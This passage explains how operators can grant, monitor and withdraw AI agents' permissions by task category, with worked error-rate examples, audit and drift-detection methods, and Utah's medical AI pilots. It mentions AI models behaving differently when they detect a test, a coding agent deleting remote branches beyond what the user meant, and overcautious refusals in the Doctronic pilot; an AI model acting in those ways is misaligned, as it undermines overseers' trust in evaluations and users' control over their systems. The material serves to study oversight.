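Ten seconds is a short lag for real equipment. In the 2003 Iraq war, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Better "Blue Force" Tracking*, troops saw their own position update within 10 to 15 seconds, but the positions of other friendly units took several minutes to update. An army that had tested its soldiers only with a live map would not have known how many friendly troops they would shoot when using the delayed one.

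### Three kinds of shift

A difference between the cases in a test and the cases in use is called distribution shift. How much of the old measurement an operator can keep depends on what has changed:

| What changes | Example in the shop | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate | Fewer of the refunds requested are due | Error rates by true class |
| The mix of inputs | More requests involve gift cards | The error rate for each kind of request in the test |
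| The right answer for a given input | The shop shortens its returns period | Nothing, until someone measures again |

The first row follows from a short proof in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The true class affects the agent's answer only through the request it reads. If requests for refunds that are due look the same as before, the agent will get the same share of them wrong. Predictive values do change, which is why Patriot's classifications became so unreliable when the sky was full of friendly aircraft.

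When the mix of inputs changes, the average error rate changes too. The agent gets 9% of gift-card refunds wrong but only 0.1% of other refunds. Suppose the shop had never separated the two. If gift cards went from a tenth of refunds to a third after Christmas, the overall error rate would rise from 1% to 3.1%, past the 2.8% limit. With separate rates, the shop could have predicted this rise, but it can't predict the error rate for a kind of request that its test left out. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, advise testing on inputs like those the system will receive, because the estimates hold only for such inputs.

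A change in the correct answer is the hardest kind to notice. If a shop cuts its returns period from 60 days to 30, a refund request on day 45 no longer qualifies, but an agent with the old policy will still pay it. The requests and the agent's answers look the same as before, so only someone who checks the answers against the new policy will find the mistake.

A new base rate also changes what a given input implies, and Bayes' rule predicts by how much if only the base rate has changed. In Lipton and colleagues' example, a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in ordinary times and stronger evidence in an epidemic. They think the assumption that only the base rate changes is reasonable for diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms, and a disease can become more common without its symptoms changing. The assumption is less plausible for refunds if the people making undue requests have changed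 as well as grown in number.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

If only the base rate has changed, the operator can work out the new one without checking a single case. Call the agent's hit rate h, its false-alarm rate f and the unknown base rate b. The share of cases in which the agent says "yes" is

share of "yes" = b × h + (1 − b) × f

The operator knows h and f from the test and can count the "yes" answers, so

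**b = (share of "yes" − f) ÷ (h − f)**

In the shop's test of 1,000 refund requests, refunds were due on 80%, and the agent had a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. It paid 758 requests. Suppose it now pays only 586 in 1,000, with the same hit and false-alarm rates. The new base rate is (0.586 − 0.07) ÷ 0.86, or 60%. Of the 586 payments, 28 are wrong, which is 4.8%, compared with 1.8% in the test. The agent is still right 93% of the time overall, but its payments now exceed the 2.8% error limit and need a clerk's approval. Its refusals have improved from 77% correct to 90%.

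With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives one equation per class. The operator solves them together using the confusion matrix, a table of how often the system gives each answer for each true class. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true base rates as the data grow, if every class appeared in the test and the system's answers distinguish the classes. Epidemiologists had already used a version of this method in 1966.

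Saerens and colleagues proposed another method in 2002, which uses the model's probabilities as well as its answers. It starts from the old base rate, adjusts each case's probability, takes the average as the new base rate, and repeats until the base rate stops changing. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes this as maximum likelihood estimation that uses the model's outputs in place of the true probabilities, so the result depends on how accurate those outputs are.

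When the class is rare, a small error in the measured false-alarm rate can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. Suppose one login in a thousand is by a thief. The login agent, with 99% hits and 1% false alarms, freezes 1,098 of 100,000 logins, and the formula correctly estimates the thieves' share at 0.1%. But if the shop's test had put the false-alarm rate at 0.9%, the formula would give 0.2%, and at 1.1% it would give a negative number.

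The shop also cannot tell from the count of answers why the count changed. The agent might be paying 586 requests because fewer refunds are due, or because it has started refusing valid claims. If 80% of requests were still due a refund, 586 payments would mean that the agent's hit rate had dropped to about 72%. The shop has to check some cases to find out which explanation is right.

### Shifts that the permission causes

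Granting an agent a permission gives people a reason to change what they send it. For example, people gain little by making a refund request look routine until the agent can pay refunds without human approval.

Staff who dislike waiting for approval may, without meaning any harm, describe a task so that it falls into a trusted category. If the shop's employees entered the account type by hand and filed just two full accounts a month as "nearly empty", it would be worth reviewing every deletion in that category, based on the figures used earlier. This is another reason to define categories by facts that software can check.

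Thieves will imitate whatever the agent trusts. Suppose they add 100 undue requests to the original 1,000, written to resemble ones that the agent pays, and it pays half of them. Now 64 of its 808 payments are wrong, or 7.9%. The base-rate correction would give 2.2%, well within the limit, because it assumes that the agent still pays only 7% of undue requests.

Removing the reviewer changes the process too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) points out that a clean record of approved actions bounds the failure rate with review, but the operator needs to know the rate without it. The two rates can differ widely. Samani and Atkeson cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems, and 88 were valid after a checking program sent back the faulty ones for revision. An operator who saw only the second result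 and removed the checker would have been left with 40 valid plans. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend recording each output before anyone corrects it.

A model update makes old evidence out of date even if the requests stay the same. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced a larger language model with a small one in a system that answers from retrieved documents. Against a target of 10%, the miss rate was 15.4% with a threshold set on the old model's scores and 8.9% with one set on fresh cases. Most operators replace a model with a better one, but a model that is better on average can still be worse at deletions.

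A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, in which case the test results may not apply to its ordinary work.

### How unreviewed work hides its errors

While clerks approve every refund, each mistake they catch goes into the record. Once the agent issues refunds without approval, the shop hears about mistakes mainly from customers. Someone whose valid claim the agent refused will complain, but someone who received money by mistake probably won't. The number of reported errors can therefore fall because clerks no longer review the refunds.

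Past audits can't, on their own, show how often a system errs once auditing stops. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves this for payments that a fraud-detection system approves automatically. Whatever the past audits found, today's unaudited approvals might all be right or all be wrong, and the operator would have the same data in both cases. Past audits are evidence about today's error rate only if the operator assumes some limit on how fast that rate can change.

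The remedy is to keep checking a random share of the unreviewed decisions. The selection has to be random, since a clerk who picks suspicious cases learns about suspicious cases. It doesn't have to be uniform, as long as the operator knows each case's chance of selection. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use this to concentrate the work where errors are likely:

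1. Audit every decision in which the system's confidence is below a threshold.
2. Spot-check the others with a small fixed probability.
3. Divide each error found by the probability of having audited it, so that an error from a 5% spot check counts as 20.
4. Raise the threshold sharply after an error in a spot check, and lower it slightly after an error in a low-confidence case.

Suppose the shop does this for a month of 900 refunds. It audits all 100 low-confidence refunds and finds 12 errors, then spot-checks 40 of the other 800 and finds one. One error in 40 suggests about 20 in the 800, so the estimated total is 32 errors in 900 refunds (3.6%). Dividing the 13 errors found by the 140 refunds audited would give 9.3%, which is far too high because the shop audited a larger share of the doubtful refunds.

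Gibbs and colleagues proved that step 4 keeps the share of the system's errors that escape an audit close to a chosen target, however the cases change. They acknowledge that the guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 5% spot check, their bound allows the share to be at least 20 percentage points off target after 100 errors, and the shop's deletions would take nearly 17 years to produce that many. The proof assumes that auditors recognise every error. If the shop's clerks recognise only two thirds of them, the true number of errors is 1.5 times the estimate.

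Audits also take up the time that automation was supposed to save. Deng simulated audits on historical records of online payments. When reviewers audited 5% of payments, people had to look at 27% in total, because there was too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%, mostly because of the audits.

In the same framework, the operator has to add an allowance for the age of the evidence to the upper bound on the error rate. On one day in the simulation, the record held 6,643 audited payments, 85 of them fraudulent, with an average age of 15 days. The upper bound was 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. If the operator assumed no change since the audits, the system could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments, and 1.5% of those were fraudulent. If the operator had allowed for the error rate to rise by even 0.007 percentage points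 a day, the permission would have lapsed.

Over the whole simulation, the system handled 84% of payments alone with no allowance for change, 5% with an allowance of 0.05 percentage points a day, and none with 0.1. The operator has to choose the allowance because the right one can't be determined from the data. Too small an allowance is dangerous. In another simulation, where the true error rate was slightly over the limit, the system was wrongly permitted to act alone in up to 61% of runs with an allowance half the correct size, compared with 4% with the correct one.

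### When an error should raise an alarm

Suppose a much larger shop keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, so that a wrong deletion costs $119 on average and the agent may delete accounts alone at any error rate below 1.9%. The rate is normally 0.5%. Each week someone audits 100 random deletions. If the rate rises to 2%, the audit will still find no errors in 13% of weeks. An alarm on any single error would catch the other 87%, but it would also sound in 39% of normal weeks. A higher threshold trades one mistake for the other, as it does for the agent itself:

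| Errors in 100 audits that raise an alarm | Normal weeks with an alarm (0.5% errors) | Bad weeks with an alarm (2% errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39% | 87% |
| 2 or more | 9% | 60% |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 32% |

Only more evidence can both reduce false alarms and catch more real problems. If the shop combines four weeks of audits and raises an alarm at five errors in 400, it will get an alarm in 5% of normal periods and 90% of bad ones, but it may have to wait a month for that alarm.

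In this case the wait costs little. At an error rate of 2%, a $1.50 review saves $1.59, so the shop has lost 9 cents per deletion because the alarm came late. If the rate jumped to 20%, every unreviewed deletion would lose about $14, but the first week's audit would find around 20 errors. Audits detect large changes faster than small ones, which is roughly what an operator needs when the losses are moderate.

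Weekly audits protect much less against rare, costly errors. If wrong deletions were permanent and cost $2,000 each, the error limit would be 0.11%. A rise from 0.05% to 0.5% would then be serious, and 61% of weekly audits would miss it completely. For such a category, the operator needs many more audits, a way to undo the action, or a person's approval.

### Monitoring that never stops

A monitor that runs for years has the same problem as a test whose results someone keeps checking before it ends. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that an ordinary test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model never changes.

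The classic alternative is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score that goes up with each error and down with each correct case, and it raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. The score never falls below zero, so a long good record doesn't delay the alarm by much. To distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 0.5%, the operator would add about 91 points for each error and subtract one for each correct deletion. False alarms will still occur eventually, and the operator sets the average time between them by choosing the threshold.

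Newer monitors limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long they run. Many use the imaginary gambler from sequential testing, who here bets that something has gone wrong. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) compared methods with and without this stricter guarantee and found that the guarantee makes monitors slower to raise an alarm.

In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the delay by adding cheap labels from a second model to a few human ones. They monitored a small language model that answered questions. At each step, they had a human label for one answer and only the second model's labels for 15 others. The method uses the human labels to correct for the second model's mistakes, so poor labels from that model slow the alarm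 but don't invalidate it.

From step 200, the questions became too hard for the monitored model. Its average error since the start passed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500. The alarm came at about step 530 with the human labels alone, and at about 450 with a stronger labelling model, GPT-4.1. In a test where the researchers gradually added visual noise to images, the error passed the limit at step 600 and the alarms came at about 760 and 800. A third method, which used no human labels, never raised an alarm.

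At 100 audits a week, a delay of 220 human labels is a little over two weeks. The shop should expect a longer delay, because a sudden failure on hard questions is much easier to detect than a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 2%. The experiments also accepted up to a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, which is a loose limit.

An error rate averaged since the start is also slow to reflect changes. If the larger shop's agent had an error rate of 0.5% for 50 weeks and the rate then rose to 2%, the average would take another 25 weeks to reach 1%. An operator deciding whether a permission is justified today should give more weight to recent cases.

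When labels come late or not at all, an operator can monitor the inputs instead. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) compares an image classifier's uncertainty on new pictures with its uncertainty on a fixed reference set. In an earlier version of the method, the running score of evidence for a shift falls while the inputs are normal and has to recover once they change, so the method responds more slowly the longer nothing has happened. The new version gives part of the weight to a fresh score started at every step. When heavily corrupted images followed 8,000 clean ones, its median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier version. The paper also proves that some increase in delay over time is unavoidable under this kind of guarantee.

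This gives an early warning without anyone checking an answer, but it doesn't measure the error rate. A harmless change in the pictures could trigger a warning. It would also miss a change like the shop's shorter returns period, since the requests would look the same as before.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* notes that methods which keep resetting their own confidence threshold keep running through a harmful shift, so their output doesn't reveal it. Within 5,000 steps, the paper's separate monitor raised an alarm in all 210 simulated runs with a harmful shift and in none of the 240 without one.

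### Withdrawing a permission

An alarm protects people only if it leads to a change in what the agent is allowed to do. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent gain autonomy in a skill only if its record is good enough and a person authorises the step. The agent would lose that autonomy automatically when the share of its outputs that people correct passes a limit, or when its inputs look too unfamiliar. To get it back, the agent would have to qualify again and obtain a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja work for a company that builds such a system, and their small trial didn't test the withdrawal rule.

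The asymmetry makes sense where an unnecessary withdrawal takes up some clerks' time and a late one lets errors through. But a false alarm does more harm the longer the agent takes to qualify again. The shortest test takes four days for the original shop's refunds and 27 months for permanent deletions. In a slow category, the operator could suspend the permission at the first alarm, audit a few hundred recent decisions, and require a full new test only if the audit confirms the problem.

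The correction rate is also a poor trigger on its own, because it falls when reviewers stop paying attention. Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors to detect this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests comparing approvals with outcomes for each kind of action. If people approve more of an agent's changes without editing them but later undo more of them, the agent should not get more autonomy. The shop could make the same comparison for refunds by counting how many it later has to reverse.

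An operator doesn't need an alarm to detect changes it makes itself. When the shop installs a new model, rewrites the prompt or changes its returns policy, it knows that the old evidence may no longer apply. It can suspend the affected permissions that day and test again, instead of waiting until enough customers have lost their accounts to reveal a problem.

All of this assumes that people are available to take the work back. In Deng's simulation with bank card payments, people reviewed 46% of cases on average, but in at least one hour in twenty they had to review every case. If the shop has kept only enough clerks for gift-card refunds, withdrawing the AI's autonomy will send them ten times as many refunds as usual, and customers will wait while the clerks catch up.

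## Medical AI that acts alone on some kinds of case

In October 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Its rules resemble the shop's. The system handles one narrow category, doctors approve its first decisions, and it gets more freedom if its record is good. Other medical systems report on certain chest X-rays, or screen people for diabetic eye disease, without a doctor looking at the image.

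### Acne treatments in Utah

The system belongs to Nolla Health, a start-up. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face, and the AI recommends a treatment. Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxed the state's rules for 12 months. The agreement also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

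According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, hormones or isotretinoin, a much stronger acne drug. Some facts about a patient, such as being under 18, being pregnant or breastfeeding, or having severe acne, are "hard stops" that block the prescription or send the case to a doctor.

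Ordinary software can check most of these once it has the facts. Severity is an exception if the AI judges it from the photographs, because the AI then decides whether the patient belongs in the category it is allowed to treat alone.

The state describes three stages:

1. Two independent doctors approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The AI issues prescriptions itself, and doctors review them weekly. To get here, it needs at least 95% agreement with the doctors and no missed hard stops.
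3. Doctors check a monthly sample of at least 10% of cases, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the first stage covers 100 patients and the second about 500 more. The state gives no number of patients in its description, but it expects the AI to meet the standard for stage two "across hundreds of cases", which 100 patients might not provide.

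If the doctors find nothing wrong with the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 with nothing wrong, it could be as high as 0.6%. If the doctors noticed only two thirds of mistakes, these upper bounds would be 4.5% and 0.9%.

The state's standard also allows some disagreement between the AI and its reviewers. An AI that agreed with them in 95% of 100 cases could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%. With the same result over 500 cases, the true rate could still be about 7%. That may be fine for choosing between two creams, since doctors presumably differ over that too and a poor choice is easy to change.

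The hard stops have a stricter standard because missing one could do more harm, but they will also have the least evidence. Suppose 20 of the first 500 patients should trigger one (an invented figure). If the AI catches all 20, it could still be missing up to 14% of such patients. The state could get better evidence from simulated patients, and it does have outside firms stress-test the safeguards. Fadul also mentions more than 10,000 cases that Nolla tested before the launch, but doesn't say how many the AI got wrong.

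Under the pilot's automatic withdrawal rule, the company must report any severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, and every prescription then needs a doctor's approval again. A single event triggers the rule, so applying it doesn't require estimating how often such events happen.

### Renewing old prescriptions

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with a company called Doctronic, covers a simpler job. Its AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, gives the procedure:

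1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a prescription database.
3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working.
4. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

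Under the original agreement, doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients. For the next 1,000, they would review every decision after it was made. After that they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and doctors checked 50, they would see no errors in 36% of months even if 2% of renewals were wrong. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

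Those counts covered all drugs together. The agreement's drug list gives each drug a class, such as "cardiovascular" or "mental health and brain health", but the class did not affect the amount of review. If only five of the first 250 patients had taken blood thinners, the AI could have begun renewing blood thinners without prior approval after five cases, and five cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate of 45%.

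According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. 250 prescriptions without an error would put the group's error rate below about 1.2%. The state also removed butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) from the list.

This is a fairly pure example of permission by category, though the groups may still be too broad. If they match the classes in the original list, ibuprofen is in the same group as hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug that can damage the retina over years of use, so patients need regular eye checks. Two hundred and fifty correct painkiller renewals wouldn't show that the AI asks hydroxychloroquine patients about those checks.

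### The first results

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months, when doctors were still approving everything. The last column here follows from the percentages:

| The AI's answer | Share of requests | Doctors agreed | Disagreements per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 65 |
| Don't renew, pass to a doctor | 28% | 69% | 87 |

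The agreement required Doctronic to report the two answers separately. This is useful because the combined figure, about 85% agreement, does not show that most of the disagreements were over excessive caution. Unnecessary caution takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient's medicine, but a wrong renewal could hurt someone, so the 9% is the more worrying figure.

The share of renewals that the first doctor didn't approve probably overstates the AI's error rate. In those cases, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the renewal. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. That figure is generous, because second doctors reviewed only the renewals that first doctors hadn't approved, so their reviews could only raise it. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to a few, so neither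 figure gives the true error rate.

The sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own. The state has started an independent review.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many of its refusals were overcautious. That might well be an improvement, but the 91% was measured at the stricter setting, so Doctronic would have to measure again.

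The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. These findings all describe the AI with a doctor approving each renewal, so they are weak evidence about the AI acting alone.

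Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases, while the agreement calls for a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. If reviewers found no errors, 1,000 reviews would put the error rate below 0.3%, but 100 would only put it below 3%.

### What doctors objected to

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They argued that every refill needs a clinical decision about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one could spend months or years on outdated treatment (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also objected that nobody had consulted the board.

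The state refused. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that the AI assesses the same things a doctor would, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. It argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was approving every renewal.

That last point is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it doesn't address the board's worry about later phases. Phase one can address that worry only if the reviewing doctors can find out things the AI didn't. A doctor who sees only the AI's notes can't catch an abnormal blood test the patient forgot to mention, so will record agreement with a wrong renewal.

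The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records, and compares the pilot with the information clinicians ordinarily have when they renew prescriptions. Doctronic had argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questionnaire could be better than a rushed approval even if it is worse than a proper consultation. The 91% figure doesn't measure how often clinicians do each.

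The argument continues. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. By then the board's complaint about consultation had had some effect. The state had set up a joint working group with the board, and Boyd, the head of the AI office, told KSL that board members were involved in developing the acne pilot. Federal regulators seem unlikely to settle the matter. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

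### Chest X-rays with nothing wrong

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, gained European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It may issue a report only when it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. All other X-rays go to a radiologist.

Normal scans are the easiest to report on. An abnormal scan needs someone to describe the problem, judge how urgent it is and compare it with earlier images, while one normal report is much like another. Wrongly reporting a scan as normal is dangerous, since a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm and nobody will look at the scan again. But the software can use extremely strict criteria for calling a scan normal, because a radiologist reads any doubtful scan as usual.

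*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested an AI system on chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three specialist radiologists determined the correct readings.

| Right answer | AI reports "normal" | AI leaves it to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 309 | 429 |
| Abnormal, not critical | 9 | 474 | 483 |
| Critical | 1 | 616 | 617 |

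The AI missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal scans (0.9%). The hospitals' original reports had missed 28% of them and 6.5% of the critical ones, although a radiologist answering a specific clinical question may leave out minor findings on purpose.

Because the threshold was so strict, the AI would have handled only 8.5% of the scans on its own. Of the 130 scans it called normal, 10 were not (7.7%). This rate is higher than the 0.9% because almost three quarters of the patients in the study had something wrong with them.

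The system would do better where most people are healthy. If four in five scans were normal and the AI kept the same error rates for each class, it would handle about 23% of the work, and 0.8% of its "normal" reports would be wrong. Hospitals can check how it performs on their own scans before switching it on. Oxipit has them start with an audit of past scans, followed by a supervised period.

The Danish study used old scans that radiologists had already reported, so no patient depended on the AI's answer. It is good evidence of the software's accuracy in those hospitals, but it can't show how the system performs in use. One critical miss in 130 is also too little data to establish the true rate, which could be as high as about 3.6% by the usual 95% upper confidence bound.

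### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and early treatment prevents much of this. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for the damage in photographs that staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery can take. Without a specialist checking the photographs first, it recommends either seeing an eye specialist or coming back for another test in 12 months.

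The evidence came from a trial that enrolled 900 people at 10 clinics, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The researchers set minimums in advance of 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease correctly detected, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy people correctly cleared. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could be below 85%.

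IDx-DR missed about one in eight people with the diabetic eye disease it tests for, far more than ChestLink's one in 110. Both standards can be reasonable because patients would get different care without the systems. A radiologist will read any X-ray that ChestLink doesn't report. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it noted that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year. For them, a test that finds most of the disease is much better than no test. The damage also usually develops slowly, so the next year's test may catch what this one missed. The argument is weaker for patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist, because the specialist might also have spotted glaucoma or another disease that IDx-DR doesn't look for.

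Both answers depend on how common the disease is. If one patient in ten had it, about half of the referrals would be unnecessary, but only 1.5% of the people sent home would have the disease.

The authorisation excludes many of the people for whom a miss would be most dangerous. The system is for adults aged 22 or over who have no existing diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. It isn't for people who are pregnant, have symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or have had certain eye treatments. These people need to see an eye specialist, as do people whose photographs the system can't read.

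In the trial, the system could read the photographs of 96% of participants, but clinics may not match that in everyday work. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) followed a different system, from Google, in clinics in Thailand. That system rejected 21% of the images, often because nurses had taken them in poorly lit rooms. Rejecting a bad photograph is cautious, but some of those patients then had to travel to a specialist at another hospital, and the nurses could see that many of them had nothing wrong.

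## How permissions for AI agents are set today

Regulators decided how much the medical systems could do alone. For AI agents that write code, send email or buy things, the developer usually sets the default permissions, and the user or an employer can change them. Few of these permissions depend on a measured error rate for each category of task, and most public figures on agents' work are not detailed enough to set permissions that way.

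### Performance by kind of work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on freelance jobs that clients paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with what a professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent's automation rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

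These averages combine very uneven results. Agents take minutes to finish some coding and digital art jobs that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Success rates didn't fall on jobs that take people longer, so an operator can't assume short jobs are safe to hand over.

Separate rates for the 23 fields would be very rough because the average field has about ten projects, and an agent that completed all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to 26%. The index also leaves out customer service, project management and anything that needs live contact with people, as United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* points out. So the shop can't use it to predict how an agent will handle order questions.

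GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers tasks from many occupations. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on tasks from retail, wholesale and government, and that models were strongest on discrete, well-defined projects. Claude Opus 5.5 leads a newer version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with an Elo score of 1866, nine points ahead of the next model. Elo scores rank models against each other, so they don't measure how often the leading model is wrong.

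Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in these tests are self-contained and clearly specified, so even very high scores wouldn't mean that an agent could take over a whole job.

### Failures that do harm

To set a permission, an operator needs to know the rate of harmful errors, which a benchmark's success rate doesn't measure. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The other 27.4% could include a form the agent never finished and a customer record it overwrote, which would count equally as failures.

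A benchmark can also count a harmful action as a success. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent started deleting branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A test that checked only whether the old branches were gone would have passed the agent.

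Automatic grading can distort the figures further. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. On newer models, it accepted far more projects than people did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking AI-generated picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help someone choose between agents, but an operator who used it to set a permission would underestimate the error rate.

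One company, Meta, has measured a harm rate. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post, describes a system that reviews changes to the company's software according to their risk. Each developer was submitting 51% more changes, but reviewers had no more time. The system reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. The accepted changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes reviewed by people.

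If the system accepts the low-risk changes and leaves the rest to people, the two rates describe different kinds of change, and the rate for people would be higher even if they reviewed perfectly. The fifty-fold difference therefore doesn't mean that the system reviews code fifty times better than people do. Its low rate is still good evidence for letting it keep accepting the kind of change it accepts now.

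### Fixed lists and spending limits

The simplest products require approval for a fixed list of actions. According to *Safety and approvals*, by the French company Mistral, its agent Work asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. Reading needs no approval. The list doesn't change with the agent's record, so an agent that has sent a thousand correct emails still asks before sending the next one.

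ChatGPT lets users choose how much it may do in a connected app, such as an email account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives four settings:

- Always ask.
- Read without asking, but ask before making changes.
- Take low-risk actions without asking. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- Take every supported action without asking.

Users can choose different settings for two accounts in the same app. The last option may be available for a single app, but the standard account-wide menu doesn't offer it. OpenAI considers an action riskier if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include purchases, invitations and changes to security settings. The criteria don't include how often ChatGPT gets the action wrong.

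Some limits directly cap the damage an agent can do. OpenAI and Visa plan to let agents make purchases under spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements set by the user, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). A $50 cap on each purchase keeps the direct loss from one wrong purchase to about $50, whatever the agent's error rate. But the agent could make the same wrong purchase a hundred times, so the user also needs a cap on total spending.

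### Sandboxes

Coding agents take too many actions for a person to approve each one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, therefore works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. By default, it can read files, edit those in one chosen folder and run commands locally, but it can't use the network. It needs approval only to go beyond these limits.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone.

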